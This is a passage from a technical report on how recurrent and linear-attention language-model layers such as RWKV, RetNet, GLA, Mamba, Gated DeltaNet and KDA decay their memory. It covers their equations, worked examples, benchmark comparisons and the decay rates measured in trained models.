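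The trained number u, called a bonus, initially reduces the current token's weight to between 0.18 and 0.49 times that of a previous token with the same key. It matters most in channels with λ near 0, which combine the current token with only the one before it.

Unlike linear attention, RWKV-4 has no query to compare with its keys, so e^(k_t) is just the weight that token t receives in the average. A gate called the receptance, computed from the current and previous tokens, then controls how much of the average passes through. The layer can give important tokens more weight when it stores them, but it cannot look up one of them later by its key.

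Dividing by b makes forgetting relative, as GroupNorm does in RetNet. The numerator and denominator decay at the same rate, so their ratio changes only when new tokens add enough weight. Suppose a channel with λ = 0.9 (a time constant of 9.5 tokens) stores a value with weight 1. If the next 50 tokens each have a weight of 0.0001, the old value still makes up 84% of the average, although its contribution to the numerator has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size. Judging by the eigenvalue alone can therefore underestimate how long such a channel's output depends on an old token.

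A fixed decay also restricts how the model can forget. Older recurrent networks use gates to change a unit's decay based on the input, for example from 0.8 to 0.5. The RWKV project's documentation suggests that a model can get the same effect by moving information from a channel with decay 0.8 to one with decay 0.5. It says the decay is kept independent of the data to allow parallel training, although RWKV-6 later made the decay depend on the data and still trained efficiently.

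### The decays that RWKV-4 learned

Peng and colleagues plotted the decay λ for every channel in each of the 12 layers of their 169-million-parameter model. It is close to 0 for many channels in the first layer and very close or equal to 1 for several channels in the last layers. They interpret the fast-decaying channels as doing local work such as parsing, and the slow-decaying ones as preserving information across the text.

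The plot is weak evidence that training creates slow modes, because much of the pattern was there from the start. Peng and colleagues say themselves that it comes partly from the initial values, and their formula makes it possible to work out how much. In layer l of L, channel i of d starts with

ln w = −5 + 8 (i/(d−1))^(0.7 + 1.3 l/(L−1))

where i and l count from 0. (The paper calls this quantity w, but the program in EasyDeL, a software library that includes RWKV-4, exponentiates the stored number before using it.) The slowest channel in every layer therefore starts with a time constant of e⁵, or 148 tokens. The middle channel starts at 1.1 tokens in the first layer and 20 in the last. About half of the last layer's channels begin with λ above 0.95, compared with 14% of the first layer's.

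A time constant of 148 tokens corresponds to λ = 0.993, which is hard to distinguish from 1 on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the slow channels stayed near their initial values or moved to time constants of many thousands of tokens.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, tested the effect of the trained decays more directly by rescaling them in the same 169-million-parameter model. He then measured how much weight late tokens gave to each earlier token, and correlated this with the size of that token's key and with how recent the token was.

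| Decay | Correlation with key size | Correlation with recency |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| As trained | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Making the decay stronger than in training raised the correlation with recency toward 0.43. So at the trained values, a token's content and age mattered about equally. The unmodified layers were trained with the original decays, so the results at the extremes show what the decay controls, not how a model trained without it would behave.

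Peng and colleagues also traced how a larger RWKV-4 model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the words naming the tower, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer. The model retrieved the fact in layer 4, just after reading "The Eiffel". Layer 20 was then mainly responsible for carrying it forward to the word "of", where the model had to name the city. The gap is only a few words, so a channel with a modest time constant could have carried the fact.

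### RWKV-5's matrix state

Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, replaced the numerator and denominator with a matrix. RWKV-5, which they call Eagle, divides its channels into heads of 64, and each head has a 64-by-64 state:

S_t = diag(λ₁, …, λ₆₄) S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ

The transition matrix has the decays on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each row of the state has its own eigenvalue, which applies to all 64 entries in that row. The receptance now serves as a query. The current token still gets a separate trained weight, and normalising each head's output replaces the denominator. As in RWKV-4, the decays are learned during training and do not vary from token to token. Peng and colleagues trained them at twice the learning rate of the other parameters.

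In this design, how long a value lasts depends on the key the layer stores it under. Suppose a head has two rows, with decays of 0.999 and 0.9. After 100 tokens, a value stored under the key (1, 0) retains 90% of its size, while a value stored under (0, 1) has almost vanished. With the key (0.6, 0.8), the part in the second row disappears, and a query with the same key returns 33% of the value. Since the layer computes each key from the text, a token's content can affect how long its value lasts, even though the decays are fixed.

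RWKV-5's initial time constants are also longer, ranging from 2.7 to 403 tokens in every layer. The middle channel starts at 19 tokens in the first layer and 116 in the last. The complete state, including some stored inputs, has 66 numbers per channel, compared with five in RWKV-4. In tests on books, RWKV-5 predicted text beyond the first 2,048 tokens much better than RWKV-4. RWKV-5 combined the larger state and slower initial decays with several other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

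### Comparisons with transformers

In 2023, Sun and colleagues presented RetNet as a successor to the transformer. They trained both on 100 billion tokens, and RetNet had lower perplexity above about 2 billion parameters. At 6.7 billion, it averaged 69.5% on seven tests of reading and common sense, against 66.1% for the transformer. It also generated text 8.4 times as fast with an 8,000-token context.

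RetNet's perplexity improved from 13.09 to 12.14 when the context grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens, but only to 11.98 with 2,048. The transformer, which has no fixed decay, showed the same pattern, going from 13.55 to 12.56 and then 12.35, so RetNet's short time constants probably don't explain why the second doubling helped so little.

In the later comparison by Yang and colleagues, described above, a RetNet with 1.3 billion parameters had higher perplexity than the transformer and was far worse at extracting facts from web pages. Sun and colleagues saw an advantage only in larger models, so these perplexities do not contradict theirs outright. The retrieval result is more informative, because none of the seven tests from 2023 measures how well a model finds a particular fact in a long text.

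Peng and colleagues made a more modest claim for RWKV-4, and later results supported it better. They found that it performed on par with transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, on an average of 12 tasks. The 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues compares models of about 170 million parameters trained on identical data. RWKV-4 averaged 47.7%, the transformer Pythia 47.9%, Mamba 50.1% and RWKV-6 50.7%. RWKV-6 has both a matrix state and decays that depend on the input, so its lead over RWKV-4 doesn't show how much each contributes.

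At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-5 averaged 71.5% on nine English tests, close to Llama 2's 71.1% but behind Mistral's 75.8%, though the three models had different training data. On a set of tasks with texts of up to 4,000 tokens, a version of RWKV-5 tuned to follow instructions scored 16.8%, while the corresponding versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored 24.1% and 39.3%.

Peng and colleagues warned in 2023 that a fixed-size state might lose details over long contexts. They also found that performance depended heavily on the order of the prompt. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-4 scored 44.2 out of 100 with a prompt written for ChatGPT. When they put the question before the two sentences, it scored 74.8. A recurrent model cannot go back over earlier text, so it does better when the question comes first and can influence what the state stores.

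*A Survey of Retentive Network* (2025) calls the fixed decay a limitation because the importance of old information varies with the task and the input. Designers had already begun to replace it. *DRetHTR* (2026), which adapts RetNet to read handwriting, describes a later version called gated retention that computes the decay from the data. The RWKV project made the same change in RWKV-6. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the next version, RWKV-7, matched the best English results among models of about 3 billion parameters.

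## Decay that depends on the input, 2023 to 2026

A fixed decay shrinks the state by the same factor at every token, whether the token is a comma, a name or the start of a new subject. Older gated networks such as the LSTM avoided this by computing a new decay at each step, but they computed it partly from their own previous state, so they had to process tokens one at a time. From 2023, several groups gave linear attention a decay that depends only on the input. All the decays in a text can then be computed before the recurrence runs, so training can still process tokens in parallel.

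### Gated linear attention

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, gave each row of the state matrix its own decay and computed all of them from the current token:

S_t = diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ

RWKV-5 has the same form, but there the decays are constants. In gated linear attention (GLA), α_t is a vector with one number between 0 and 1 for each key component:

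α_t = σ(g_t)^(1/16)

Here g_t is a vector of raw scores, a linear function of the token's input, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), applied to each score separately. Taking logarithms shows what the exponent does. The time constant of a row at a given token is

τ = 16/|ln σ(g)|

which is 16 times what it would be without the exponent. If the raw scores start near zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the decay is 0.5^(1/16) = 0.958, so the initial time constant is about 23 tokens instead of 1.4. To reach 1,000 tokens, a score has to rise to only 4.1.

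The exponent also makes it hard for a GLA layer to forget quickly. A score of −10 would shut an ordinary sigmoid gate almost completely, but in GLA it leaves 54% of the row. The layer therefore needs several tokens to clear a row, unless its scores become extreme.

Parallel training requires the running product of the decays since the start of the text. A program can multiply each query by the product up to its own token and divide each key by the product up to the key's token, but the products become too small. With decays at their initial value of 0.5^(1/16), the product after 2,048 tokens is 2^(−128), and its reciprocal is slightly too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Yang and colleagues solved this by working in chunks and subtracting logarithms instead of dividing.

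They tested how much each refinement of the decay contributes by training versions of a 340-million-parameter model on 7 billion tokens.

| Decay | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
| One per head, fixed | 16.55 |
| One per head, computed from the token | 15.56 |
| One per row, computed from the token | 14.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any decay at all. This seems to conflict with the RetNet experiments, where removing the decay raised perplexity by less than two points. RetNet may have lost less because it still had its rotation, which carries information about position. Computing the decay from the token brought a further gain of just under one point, and so did giving each row its own value. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues also let the decay vary across columns, which helped only marginally.

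### Mamba-2, HGRN2 and RWKV-6

Three other models use the same recurrence with different formulas for the decay. In the table, g is again a raw score computed from the token. The last two columns give the values of g at which the decay keeps 99% and 1% of the old state. These values are for a = 0 in Mamba-2 and c = 0.5 in HGRN2, although both models learn these parameters.

| Model | Decays per head | Formula | Score to keep 99% | Score to keep 1% |
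|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | one per row | σ(g)^(1/16) | 1.7 | −74 |
| Mamba-2 | one | exp(−eᵃ ln(1 + e^g)) | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| HGRN2 | one per row | c + (1 − c) σ(g) | 3.9 | impossible |
| RWKV-6 | one per row | exp(−e^g) | −4.6 | 1.5 |

Mamba-2's decay formula simplifies to σ(−g) raised to the power eᵃ, so its gate differs from GLA's mainly in that Mamba-2 learns the exponent while GLA fixes it at 1/16. Mamba-2 has only one decay per head, for speed. The first Mamba had a separate decay for every entry of its state, which graphics processors could not handle with matrix multiplication, and this kept the state small. Using one decay per head makes matrix multiplication possible, and GLA's one decay per row is a compromise between the two designs.

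HGRN2 trains a lower bound c on each row's decay factor. A row with c = 0.9 keeps at least 90% of its content at each token, so its time constant is at least 9.5 tokens. This protects slow rows from accidental erasure, but it also prevents deliberate resets.

In RWKV-6 the time constant is e^(−g), where g is the score. Subtracting 0.69 from g doubles the time constant, whether from 10 tokens to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

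### Retention as a product

None of these layers has a single eigenvalue, so retention is the product of the decays between writing and reading. For one decay per head, the output is

o_t = Σ_i (q_t·k_i) (α_(i+1) × α_(i+2) × … × α_t) v_i

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe these two factors as how well the read matches the write and how much decay occurs between them. With one decay per row, each component of the dot product has its own product of decays. The calculation is exact because diagonal matrices all share the same eigenvectors.

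The discount depends on which tokens came in between as well as how many, so two memories of the same age can differ greatly in strength. One can still define an average time constant over a stretch of text by averaging the leaks, 1/τ, and taking the reciprocal. If half the tokens have a time constant of 1,000 tokens and half have one of 10, the average time constant is about 20 tokens.

Suppose a mode tallies praise and complaints, as before, over ten tokens that span the end of one restaurant review and the start of another. One version has a fixed decay of 0.8. The other has a gate that stays at 0.99 for ordinary words and drops to 0.01 at the boundary between reviews.

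| Token | Text | Input | State with fixed decay | Gate | State with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delicious | +1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | food | 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | and | 0 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | friendly | +1 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 1.97 |
| 5 | staff | 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
| 6 | (new review) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 7 | A | 0 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 8 | terrible | −1 | −0.38 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
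| 9 | evening | 0 | −0.30 | 0.99 | −0.97 |
| 10 | overall | 0 | −0.24 | 0.99 | −0.96 |

The correct totals are +2 at the end of the first review and −1 at the end of the passage. The gated mode gives 1.95 and −0.96, while the fixed one gives 1.21 and −0.24. No other fixed decay solves the problem. A decay of 0.99 gives 1.95 and +0.87, so the second review appears favourable. A decay of 0.5 gives 0.56 and −0.23.

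The gated mode is nearly a perfect integrator within each review. Its time constant is about 100 tokens over the first five tokens, but the single reset lowers the average to 1.9 tokens over tokens 1 to 10. A mode with a low average time constant therefore does not necessarily leak quickly all the time.

The gate depends on the layer's input, which comes from the token and the layers below, and not on the layer's state. The layer therefore can't reset itself in response to a total reaching some threshold.

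### Decay combined with the delta rule

A gate that applies to a whole row or head cannot remove one association and leave the rest, while the delta rule can replace an association but has no quick way to clear the memory. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, put the two together:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

This model, Gated DeltaNet, uses a single number per head for α_t and computes it with Mamba-2's formula. With keys of length 1, the transition matrix has the eigenvalue α_t(1 − β_t) along the current key and α_t in every direction perpendicular to it. Setting α_t near 1 gives nearly the plain delta rule, and setting it near 0 erases almost everything the head has stored. If each write is treated as a step of gradient descent, α_t acts as weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step.

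The three designs were compared on how accurately they recalled a fact planted earlier in a text. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table gives their accuracy at that length.

| Planted fact and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repeated filler | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| Number in essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
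| Long random identifier in essays | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

Repeated filler gives the model little else to store, so the best memory is one that never decays. Essays contain many things that might be worth storing, and DeltaNet loses the number among them because it cannot clear them out. The combination does best on both essay tests, though it is somewhat less accurate in the filler. Even so, its accuracy at finding a number in essays falls to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens.

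In ordinary language modelling, most of the benefit came from the gate. WikiText perplexity was 17.71 for DeltaNet, 16.56 for Mamba-2 and 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. On six retrieval tasks with real documents, the three models averaged 26.2%, 29.8% and 30.6%, while a softmax transformer trained on the same data averaged 37.0%.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the single decay with one per row, as in GLA:

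S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The layer first decays the rows, then reads what remains under the new key and writes the correction. When all the decays in a head are equal, the layer reduces to Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

The running example shows what separate decays can do. After two writes the state is (3, 5), and the third token writes the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8) with β = 1. Suppose the first fact, 3, still matters but the second, 5, has become obsolete.

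| Update | Decay | State afterwards | Answer to first query | Answer to third query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | none | (0.12, 1.16) | 0.12 | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.1 for the whole head | (0.55, 0.84) | 0.55 | 1 |
| KDA | 1 for row 1, 0.1 for row 2 | (2.28, −0.46) | 2.28 | 1 |

KDA clears the obsolete row first, so the correction for the third key is smaller and damages the first fact less. This works only if training has arranged the keys so that facts that expire together share rows.

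RWKV-7 goes a step further. Yang and colleagues give its transition matrix, in the notation used here, as

A_t = diag(d_t) − b_t a_tᵀ

The layer decays each row by its own factor, reads the old state with a_t, subtracts the result along b_t, and writes the new value under k_t. Its transition matrix reduces to that of the delta rule when every decay is 1, a_t = β_t k_t, and b_t = k_t. Because a_t, b_t, and k_t can differ, one token can erase under one key and write under another.

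### Use in the open models of 2026

These layers are now common in large models. Tan and colleagues collected the designs of openly documented models from technical reports, model cards and configuration files up to September 2026. Of these, the following use Gated DeltaNet or KDA.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | February | Gated DeltaNet | one full softmax layer for every three recurrent ones |
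| Qwen3.6 | April | Gated DeltaNet | the same |
| Kimi K3 | July | KDA | one softmax layer with compressed keys and values for every three |
| Qwen3.8 (27B and 2.4T) | August | Gated DeltaNet | one full softmax layer for every three |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Gated DeltaNet | one sparse layer for every three |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | KDA (34 layers) | 11 sparse layers |

A sparse layer applies softmax attention only to selected earlier tokens. Of the 11 high-scoring open models that Tan and colleagues compared, five have recurrent layers of this kind, and all 11 keep some way of looking up individual tokens. Large developers have therefore adopted these layers as a partial replacement for softmax attention. MiniCPM-SALA, from February 2026, still uses Lightning Attention, whose decay is fixed and does not depend on the data.

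*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes another model with three KDA layers for each full softmax layer. In its experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02, which corresponds to a 2% lower perplexity, and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. This is evidence that decay per row still helps at a larger scale than Yang and colleagues could test.

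### What eigenvalues between 0 and 1 rule out

In their standard forms, all these gates shrink the state without changing its sign. This is obvious for diagonal decays, and for Gated DeltaNet it follows from the eigenvalues α_t and α_t(1 − β_t). *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that KDA's transition matrix also has real eigenvalues, which is less clear because the matrix is not symmetric. The matrix is HD, where H = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ and D = diag(α_t). It has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2) H D^(1/2), which is symmetric, so they are real. They are at least (1 − β_t) times the smallest decay and at most the largest decay, so they lie between 0 and 1.

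This excludes the very simple task of parity, which is deciding whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd. In a long run of 1s, the tokens are identical, so a mode in the first layer has the same λ and the same input at each of them. With a constant input, a leaky integrator levels off and a perfect one keeps growing, but the correct answer alternates with each token. A perfect integrator can count the 1s and leave a later layer to decide whether the count is odd, but that layer would have to distinguish 1,000 from 1,001, and with limited numerical precision this must fail on long enough strings. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, report a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that models with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity.

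An eigenvalue of −1 solves parity. The state begins at 1, each 1 in the string multiplies it by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the final sign gives the answer. The delta rule can do this if β_t may go up to 2 instead of 1, since at β_t = 2 its eigenvalue along the key is 1 − 2 = −1. Yang and colleagues note that the same change works in Gated DeltaNet. The resulting mode does not decay, but it switches sign instead of adding up its inputs as an integrator would.

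Such steps can also rearrange the memory. With β = 2 and the key (1, −1)/√2, the transition matrix is

I − 2 k kᵀ = (0 1; 1 0)

where the semicolon separates the rows. It swaps the two rows of the state. Any reordering of five objects is a sequence of at most four swaps, so a layer that performs four delta-rule steps per token can follow five objects as someone shuffles them. Mishra and colleagues credit this extension to Siems and colleagues. Diagonal transition matrices cannot track such shuffles for arbitrarily long sequences, assuming that two classes studied in complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹, really are different. Softmax transformers face the same limit unless they write out intermediate steps. Mishra and colleagues group Gated DeltaNet with the diagonal models, which is loose, because its transition matrix is not diagonal. Its usual limit on β is what keeps it from making swaps.

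Complex eigenvalues are another solution. A mode that turns by 120° at each event returns to its starting point after three, so it can count events modulo three. RetNet rotates by a fixed angle at every token, so it cannot rotate only when an event occurs. GateLoop, a 2023 model that Yang and colleagues list beside their own, computes both the decay and the angle from the token. Irie and Gershman note that complex eigenvalues make an element-wise recurrence more expressive in theory, but that researchers often report difficulty keeping such models stable.

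Mishra and colleagues instead brought back nonlinear recurrence with M²RNN, which has a matrix state like linear attention's but applies a nonlinear function at every step. It tracked shuffles of three objects perfectly, even in sequences longer than those it trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes recurrent and softmax layers, its perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than Gated DeltaNet's, even though its recurrent state was one third the size. However, the nonlinearity prevents training from running in parallel along the text. Replacing a single recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer brought similar gains in accuracy with little loss of speed, so a model may need only a small amount of nonlinear recurrence.

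### The MIRA study

Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRA* that language benefits from oscillating modes, though it may not need them as the artificial task of parity does. They describe recurrent layers in signal-processing terms, where eigenvalues are poles, and list the poles that each design allows.

| Model | Poles |
|---|---|
| Mamba (first version) | real, between 0 and 1 |
| RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 | real, between 0 and 1 |
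| RetNet | real, from 0.968 up to 1 |
| HGRN2 | real, between 0.125 and 1 |
| DeltaNet | real, above 0 and up to 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | real, between 0 and 1 |
| MIRA | complex, magnitude at most 1 |

Luo and colleagues verified these ranges with formal proof tools, but the ranges depend on the formula analysed. For RetNet, they used only the decay γ and left out the rotation, which makes the poles complex.

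The table also describes only one token at a time, so it understates what the delta rule can do over several. Suppose a two-row memory holds a value under the key (1, 0), and three tokens with β = 1 and value 0 erase along directions at 120°, 150° and 180° to that key. Each step keeps only the part of the memory at right angles to the erased direction, so the key direction that holds the value turns by 30°. After three tokens the value is stored under (0, 1) at 65% of its original size, although every eigenvalue at each step was 0 or 1. Diagonal decays cannot move a value between keys like this, and the delta rule can do it only if the keys keep turning, which they don't in a run of identical tokens.

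MIRA passes its signal through a chain of K stages, each of which shrinks and rotates a pair of signals by amounts computed from the token. One stage gives a real pole. Two stages allow a pair of complex poles r e^(±iθ), as in the recurrence

m_t = 2r cos θ m_(t-1) − r² m_(t-2) + u_t

whose response to a single input rises and falls like a fading wave. For time constants of 100 tokens or more, the default initial values allow a turn of at most 2 radians, about a third of a circle, per time constant. The slowest modes therefore start out behaving much like ordinary leaky integrators.

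The synthetic test used a sequence of 200 four-component inputs and a target that Luo and colleagues generated with complex poles. They trained single layers of MIRA, Mamba, RWKV-7 and softmax attention, each with the same number of parameters, to predict the target. MIRA came closest. The layers with real poles failed to recover the oscillation, as expected, because a sum of N decaying exponentials with positive poles can change sign at most N − 1 times, whereas a fading wave keeps changing sign. But the target suited MIRA by design, so the result is not evidence about performance on language.

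The comparison on language used models of 65 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on educational web pages, with K, the number of stages, set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. All the versions that allow complex poles (K > 1) had lower perplexity than the real-pole version (K = 1). However, at a given width, the size of the recurrent state is proportional to K. Luo and colleagues adjusted the width to equalise the number of parameters, not the size of the state. In a separate experiment, they found that a larger state generally lowers perplexity by itself, so the advantage of K > 1 may come partly or wholly from the larger state. A fairer test would give the real-pole model a state of the same size.

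A larger comparison avoids this problem. With about 144 million parameters and a state slightly smaller than RWKV-6's, MIRA reached a perplexity of 27.75 on held-out web pages, against 31.97 for RWKV-6, 32.02 for Mamba-2 and 29.96 for a softmax transformer. All the models trained on texts of 512 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, MIRA's perplexity was 25.30 and RWKV-7's was 30.65, while Mamba-2's rose enormously. At 512 tokens, Mamba-2 and the transformer did slightly better than MIRA on the text of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. MIRA differs from these models in many ways besides its poles, and the comparison did not include Gated DeltaNet or KDA, the two designs that large open models use most.

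## Decay rates measured in trained models

A gate's formula sets the range of decays a model can use, and training determines the values within that range. In small language models, most decays are fast, with time constants of a few tokens to a few dozen. A minority of heads or channels retain information for hundreds of tokens or more.

### One architecture, several decay formulas

Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, trained models that differed only in how they computed the decay. The models had 160 million, 410 million or 1.45 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The researchers then ran the models on Shakespeare and recorded the median decay in each layer.

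The table gives results for the largest models, with one decay per row of the state. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a 0.01 difference in loss is about a 1% difference in perplexity.

| Decay formula | Decay after training | τ (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 without its trained offset | medians almost all below 0.4 | under 1.1 | 2.585 |
| GLA | medians near 0.2 in some layers | 0.6 in those layers | 2.530 |
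| HGRN2 | medians near 0.2 in some layers | 0.6 in those layers | 2.526 |
| Mamba-2 | medians around 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.513 |
| LightNet | average 0.97 | 33 | 2.561 |
| LightNet, with keys computed from the decays | average 0.99 | 100 | 2.620 |

Mamba-2's decay formula did best at all three model sizes, and at 1.45 billion parameters it slightly outperformed a softmax transformer, whose loss was 2.520. Qin and colleagues conclude that median decays around 0.8 are optimal. They attribute LightNet's poor results to attention dilution, because a layer with decays so close to 1 behaves much like a sum without decay.

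LightNet's decay formula gives every row a long memory, though. The decay is the running total of some learned weights before the current token, divided by the total including that token. With equal weights, this is (t − 1)/t at token t, so the time constant is about 1,000 tokens at token 1,000 and keeps growing. The result is therefore evidence against slow decay in every row, but not against a few slow rows among many fast ones.

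LightNet was also the only model that benefited noticeably from rotating its queries and keys. In models with one decay per head and 410 million parameters, rotation lowered LightNet's loss from 2.787 to 2.757 and changed the other models' losses by no more than 0.01. The other models probably needed position information less because their decays were well below 1, which already favours nearby tokens. This supports the earlier suggestion that RetNet's rotation softened the effect of removing its decay.

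### Starting high and falling

Qin and colleagues also tried a simpler gate, a sigmoid with a trained offset initialized so that the decay starts at a chosen value. These are the losses at 410 million parameters, compared with 2.720 for Mamba-2's formula.

| Starting decay | Starting τ (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.727 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 2.722 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 2.716 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 2.711 |

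In most layers the median fell during training, so the models moved toward shorter memory. But models whose medians started higher also ended higher and had lower losses, which is hard to reconcile with a single best median of 0.8. It seems safer to start with a long memory and let training shorten it than to start with a short one.

Having some decay mattered more than its exact value. Another experiment used a transition matrix that combined decay with a delta-style correction. At 1.45 billion parameters, the loss was 2.591 without decay, 2.507 with one decay per head and 2.498 with one per row, with both kinds of decay starting at 0.99. Removing the decay raised perplexity by about 10%, even though the layer could still erase along individual keys. Using one decay per row instead of one per head lowered perplexity by only 1%, and at 410 million parameters one per head did slightly better,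 with a loss of 2.717 compared with 2.719.

### What a median hides

Some other comparisons also weaken the case for a median decay of 0.8. TNL gives each head a fixed, hand-set decay very close to 1. Its loss at the largest model size was 2.552, about the same as the 2.550 for GLA with one learned decay per head, and it did better than that version of GLA at the two smaller sizes. When Qin and colleagues let training adjust TNL's decays, the medians dropped to around 0.8, but the loss improved only to 2.545.

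The paper concludes from results like these that the range of the decays matters more than whether they depend on the input. Input dependence still seems to help somewhat, since Mamba-2's formula with one decay per head reached a loss of 2.529. The tables give one loss per configuration and no estimate of variation between runs, so differences of a few thousandths are weak evidence.

A median also gives very little information about the slowest rows. Suppose a layer has 100 rows, 90 with a decay of 0.8 and ten with 0.999. The median is 0.8, which corresponds to a memory of 4.5 tokens. After 100 tokens, the 90 fast rows are practically empty, but the ten slow ones retain 90% of what they held, so the layer can remember the beginning of a long paragraph.

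A row's typical gate value can also overstate how long the row remembers, because frequent resets may empty it even when the gate is usually close to 1. Measuring how long a head remembers requires multiplying its decays along an actual text.

### Fifteen heads in a single layer

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, measured decay rates in a 130-million-parameter model with only one layer. The layer carries a vector of 2,496 numbers from token to token and reads from a 15-head matrix memory that follows the gated delta rule. The model's perplexity on web pages was 18.06, compared with 15.34 for a ten-layer Gated DeltaNet of the same size. A version without the matrix memory had a perplexity of 23.51, so the memory as a whole is clearly useful.

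For each head, Wang multiplied the decays along held-out text and recorded the lag at which the product fell to 1/e. Wang calls these lags half-lives, but they are time constants as this report uses the term. Six heads had time constants of 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine ranged from 5 to 322. The slowest head would retain about 0.2% of a first token's contribution at the end of a 2,048-token training sequence.

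Wang describes this as a spontaneous split into a fast pool and a slow pool, but a continuous spread of time constants might describe the heads just as well, because the gap between 3 and 5 tokens is small and the slow pool spans a factor of 64. The longest memory in the matrix still lasts far longer than the vector's. After subtracting each sequence's average state, Wang found that the vector's similarity to its later values was 0.31 after one token and close to zero by 256 tokens.

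Wang trained one model from one random seed and did not try removing the slow heads, so it is unknown whether the model uses them for long-range prediction. A single layer also has to cover every timescale, whereas the layers of a deeper model could specialise in different ones.

### Long-memory channels in Mamba

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) ran an ablation of this kind on Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave the model lists of short statements about who likes whom and asked it to complete one of the statements. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list, patterns that psychologists call primacy and recency effects in people.

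Exponential decay explains recency but not primacy, since a leaky integrator should retain the oldest item least. Airlangga and colleagues therefore looked for channels that barely leak. For each entry in a channel's state, they multiplied the decays from the second token to the end of the list. They counted a channel as long-term if more than 70% of its entries retained at least 70% of their content. These channels were sparse and clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17.

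Setting the channels' decays to zero during the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels, blocked early information from persisting there and sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels left recall largely intact. The effect was similar in a Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, although a large drop required interventions in more layers. The drop was smaller with 32 statements, probably because that model already had trouble recalling the first one.

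This is good evidence that a few slow channels carry early information. It is less clear how slow they are, because the criterion depends on the length of the list. Eight statements take up about 32 tokens, and retaining 70% over that distance requires a time constant of only about 90 tokens. The longest lists tested had 128 statements, which would require a time constant of about 1,400 tokens.

Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared the 24 layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*. Mamba's decay has the form λ^Δ, where λ is a trained constant and the timestep Δ depends on the token. The distribution of λ across all layers peaks near zero, but layers 16 and 17 have a larger share of values near 0.5.

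These numbers would mean extremely short memories if Δ were 1. With Δ = 0.01, however, a λ of 0.5 gives an actual decay of 0.993 and a time constant of 144 tokens, and a λ of 0.001 gives a time constant of 14 tokens. The spectrum therefore helps to compare layers but does not by itself measure their memory. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) reports that the heads of a trained Mamba-2 with 180 million parameters collapse into a narrow band of fast timescales. Its calculation also uses only the trained constant and leaves out the timestep, so the same caution applies.

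In many layers, the timestep Δ jumps at the first word of a sentence, so the layer discards much of its old state there, as the gate did at the boundary in the two-review example. Layers 16 and 17 react less to sentence boundaries and appear to track the story as a whole. Their timesteps also correlate with how long people spend reading each word. In one set of stories, layer 17's timesteps alone accounted for 18% of the variation in reading time.

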